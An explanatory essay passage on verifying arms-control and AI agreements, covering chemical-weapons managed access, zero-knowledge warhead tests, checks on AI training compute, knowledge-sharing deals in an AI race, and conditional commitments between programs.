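The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets a member demand an inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. To make this acceptable, it has rules for "managed access". The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed chemical. It can also open only some rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

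Suppose a plant has 20 similar rooms and inspectors may pick five at random. If one room contains banned chemicals, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. But if another room contains a legitimate military secret, they are just as likely to see it. If the banned work takes up three rooms, the chance of finding at least one rises to 60 per cent. Random access therefore works best when cheating needs a lot of space and the secrets need little. It then comes closer to meeting both of Coe and Vaynman's thresholds, which require enough access to deter cheating but too little to help an attacker.

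A host can also abuse its right to cover things up, and an inspector may be unable to tell whether it is hiding a violation or a legitimate secret. Managed access has been little tested in serious disputes, because no member requested a "challenge" inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### Measurements that answer only yes or no

Inspectors who want to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only whether it passes, for example with a green or red light. American and Russian experts worked on such devices with the IAEA from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

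Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, they could ask whether the warhead contains more than 4 kilograms of plutonium, then more than 5, and so on. Ten well-chosen questions can distinguish 1,024 possible values, so the two sides must fix the questions in advance. They must also trust the measuring device. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a pass.

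In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test in which the measuring device never records the secret. They borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Alice wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number, which is 37. She secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts. If both buckets hold 100, he has learned nothing about the 37. If Alice's cups held 37 and 30, she could try to cheat by filling the buckets with 63 and 70, but half the time Bob's pairing would give totals other than 100. Her chance of getting away with this five times in a row is about 3 per cent.

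The warhead test works in the same way.

1. The inspectors choose a warhead that they have good reason to think is genuine, for instance by picking a deployed missile at random. This warhead is the template.
2. The host privately loads two sets of detectors with a "negative" of the template's neutron image. If 370 neutrons would reach a detector through the template, the host loads it with 630 counts, which makes 1,000.
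3. The inspectors decide at random which set to use with the template and which with the warhead under test.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and the detectors add the new counts to those already there.
5. The inspectors read the totals. If the objects match, every detector shows about 1,000. If someone has replaced part of the tested warhead with a material that lets 450 neutrons through, the detector behind it shows about 1,080.

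Counts vary by chance, typically by about 32 either way at this level, so a reading of 1,080 would be suspicious but not conclusive. A longer exposure would make the difference clearer. The loaded counts also vary randomly, so that the scatter in the totals doesn't reveal the image. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons make bubbles, so there is no software for either side to tamper with.

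The host loses this protection if the objects do not match, because the totals then reveal something about the difference. Even an honest host could leak part of a warhead's design by misaligning it. The inspectors' main risk is a fake template, since a matching fake warhead would pass the test. The test also cannot detect warheads that the host never presents.

The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built the system and used it to tell apart arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes (*A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2016). Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) at MIT demonstrated another method, which uses gamma rays to compare the isotopes in two objects and a foil of secret composition to disguise the result. These experiments used stand-ins for warheads, so neither method has yet been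 shown to work on a real warhead under treaty conditions.

### Checking limits on AI computing

Inspectors of an AI data centre face a similar problem. They might want to know whether its chips are training a model larger than an agreement allows, but the evidence includes the model's weights and the developer's methods.

In one design, the data centre keeps a log of its work, with a digital fingerprint of each segment so that nobody can alter the log later. Inspectors pick segments at random, and a secure computer that both sides trust repeats the work and reports only whether the results match. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a version of this. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of a long log, checking 60 random segments would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The check fails if the developer does its forbidden training on chips that the inspectors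 don't know about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues also cautioned that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

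| Method | What the inspector learns | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Location software | Roughly where a chip is | Built by Nvidia in 2025, optional for customers |
| Signed reports from chips | Which software a chip ran | On sale, but open to physical tampering |
| Private testing of models | A test result | In use for some evaluations in 2026 |
| Repeating logged work | Whether the log is honest | Designed, with parts tested on small models |
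| Monitors attached to chips | Whether the chips' activity fits what the developer declared | Mostly designed |

The signed reports were meant to reassure customers who rent computers, but in an arms agreement the inspected state owns the chips and can take them apart. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a machine extract its keys and forge the reports.

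Private testing is further along. Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes its use with a confidential set of biosecurity questions, in a computation that took just over a minute. It also quotes researchers at Google DeepMind, who say of another arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. A government could then test a rival's model for a dangerous ability without revealing which attacks it already knows about, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues identified. But as with the warhead, the result applies only to the model the developer presents.

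These methods are still far ahead of the diplomacy. The planned US–China channel is for reporting incidents, not for verifying limits.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also give its rival a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research.

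Both states start with some ordinary AI knowledge, and the leader has more. In each period, a state that does research loses 1 point and may make a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be a breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period. The states split the benefit of what they both know, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of what it alone knows.

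Suppose each discovery is worth 0.9 points per period, and the leader has made ten discoveries to the laggard's eight. The leader gets 5.4 points per period and the laggard 3.6, before the cost of research. Under the deal, when the leader makes its eleventh discovery, it hands its ninth to the laggard. The gap stays at two, and each side gains 0.45 points per period. If the leader kept the ninth discovery, it would gain 0.9, but the laggard would resume research. The leader would then face more accidents and might lose the race.

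Stafford and Trager worked through a case in which a discovery is worth 0.9, the winner of the race gains 1 point per period and the loser loses 4.

| Gap at the start | What the leader prefers | What the laggard prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The deal | A race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | The deal | The deal | No race |
| 3 or more | A race | The deal | Race |

A deal is possible only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and with a gap of three, the leader is too likely to win to trade its discoveries for safety. If the penalty for losing drops from 4 points to 1, no gap makes a deal possible, because the leader has less to fear from a race and always prefers to keep its discoveries.

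This condition applies when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research, so no gap will prevent a race. If discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out or accept a deal.

Money can be a worse incentive than knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard not to race, the gap grows with each discovery the leader makes. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before then. The leader, expecting this, will stop paying even earlier, so the deal can collapse before it begins. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader breaks its word.

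The deal can sometimes work even when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager found cases in which the laggard would not cheat even if it could do research in secret, such as when accidents were likely or the breakthrough was far off. They also considered the case where the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader can then promise to share one at regular intervals, although a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share, which would look like cheating.

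Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The historian Dane Swango objects that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had not committed itself to helping the states that gave up weapons, and that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to win over the states without weapons. Security guarantees also played a part, so the treaty's success doesn't show how well the exchange worked on its own.

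The exchange deliberately gives the rival useful knowledge. In the model, the laggard's research goes no faster when it knows more, so old discoveries cannot help it catch up, but in reality they might. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. For AI, it may be even harder to find knowledge that is valuable to a rival but useless for building the most dangerous systems.

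### Releasing a secret only to a rival that is bound

Suppose B's army is stronger than A believes, and A demands $90 of a disputed $100. B would rather fight, since a war is worth $40 to B and $30 to A. If B could prove its strength, they might agree on $55 for A and $45 for B. But inspectors who assessed B's army would also learn which of two places is weak. A surprise attack on the weak place would gain A $20 and cost B $30, while an attack on the other would cost A $30. If A has to guess, an attack loses it $5 on average. After an inspection, A would attack, leaving B with $15. B therefore refuses the inspection, and the two go to war.

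DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, used an example like this to show why being able to prove a fact is not always enough. In their solution, B releases its information only if A is already bound to accept the agreed split and not to attack. A makes the same kind of conditional commitment. They proved that such commitments can support any feasible outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it, including all such outcomes where no side could gain without another losing.

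The commitment is useful because it is conditional. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, if A binds itself unconditionally to hold back, B gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If A binds itself to hold back only when B is bound to do the same, B gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the same general point.

Computer programs could in principle make such commitments by reading each other's code. The simplest program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which is too strict for developers who work separately. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted a more flexible program, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program to see what it would do. Without that small probability, two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, but it also means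 a cheat can sometimes exploit the program. If the probability is 1 per cent, their formula limits the cheat's gain to about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game. At 5 per cent, the limit is about 11 per cent.

Unlike the warhead test, this method reveals the secret to the rival, so B's safety depends entirely on the commitment. Code that B shares to prove its intentions might also contain the information it wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both programs in a sealed computer that erases everything if either program tries to send out forbidden information.

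Some researchers acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the necessary transparency or power to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that asking agents to reveal their source code may be impractical. In experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other, even if their knowledge was incomplete. But these were toy programs, and nobody can yet read a large neural network's commitments from its weights.

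### Why proof today may not hold tomorrow

Proof of present conduct removes private information, but it doesn't solve Fearon's commitment problem. A state can prove that it has dismantled a warhead and then build another. A company can show that its chips are idle and restart them when the inspectors leave. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a program's owner may likewise change the code after the other side has inspected it.

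Inspections under the INF Treaty were accurate about the missiles they covered, but they could not guarantee how a later Russian government would act. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991, and the inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

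Repeated inspections help if they would detect a breach before it gave the cheater a decisive lead. A missile force takes years to rebuild, but a developer that had kept its chips and methods could resume training much sooner, so checks on AI would have to be almost continuous. An agreement could also make cheating slower, for example by requiring both sides to dismantle data centres instead of switching them off.

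Stafford and Trager's exchange goes further, because the leader has a reason to keep sharing as long as the laggard could return to the race. That reason disappears when the leader makes the breakthrough. In their model, the leader does not share its last discovery, and the laggard suffers the harm of losing in every period afterwards. The laggard accepts the deal knowing this, because it expects to do worse in a race. If the leader promised to share the breakthrough too, the laggard could not enforce that promise.
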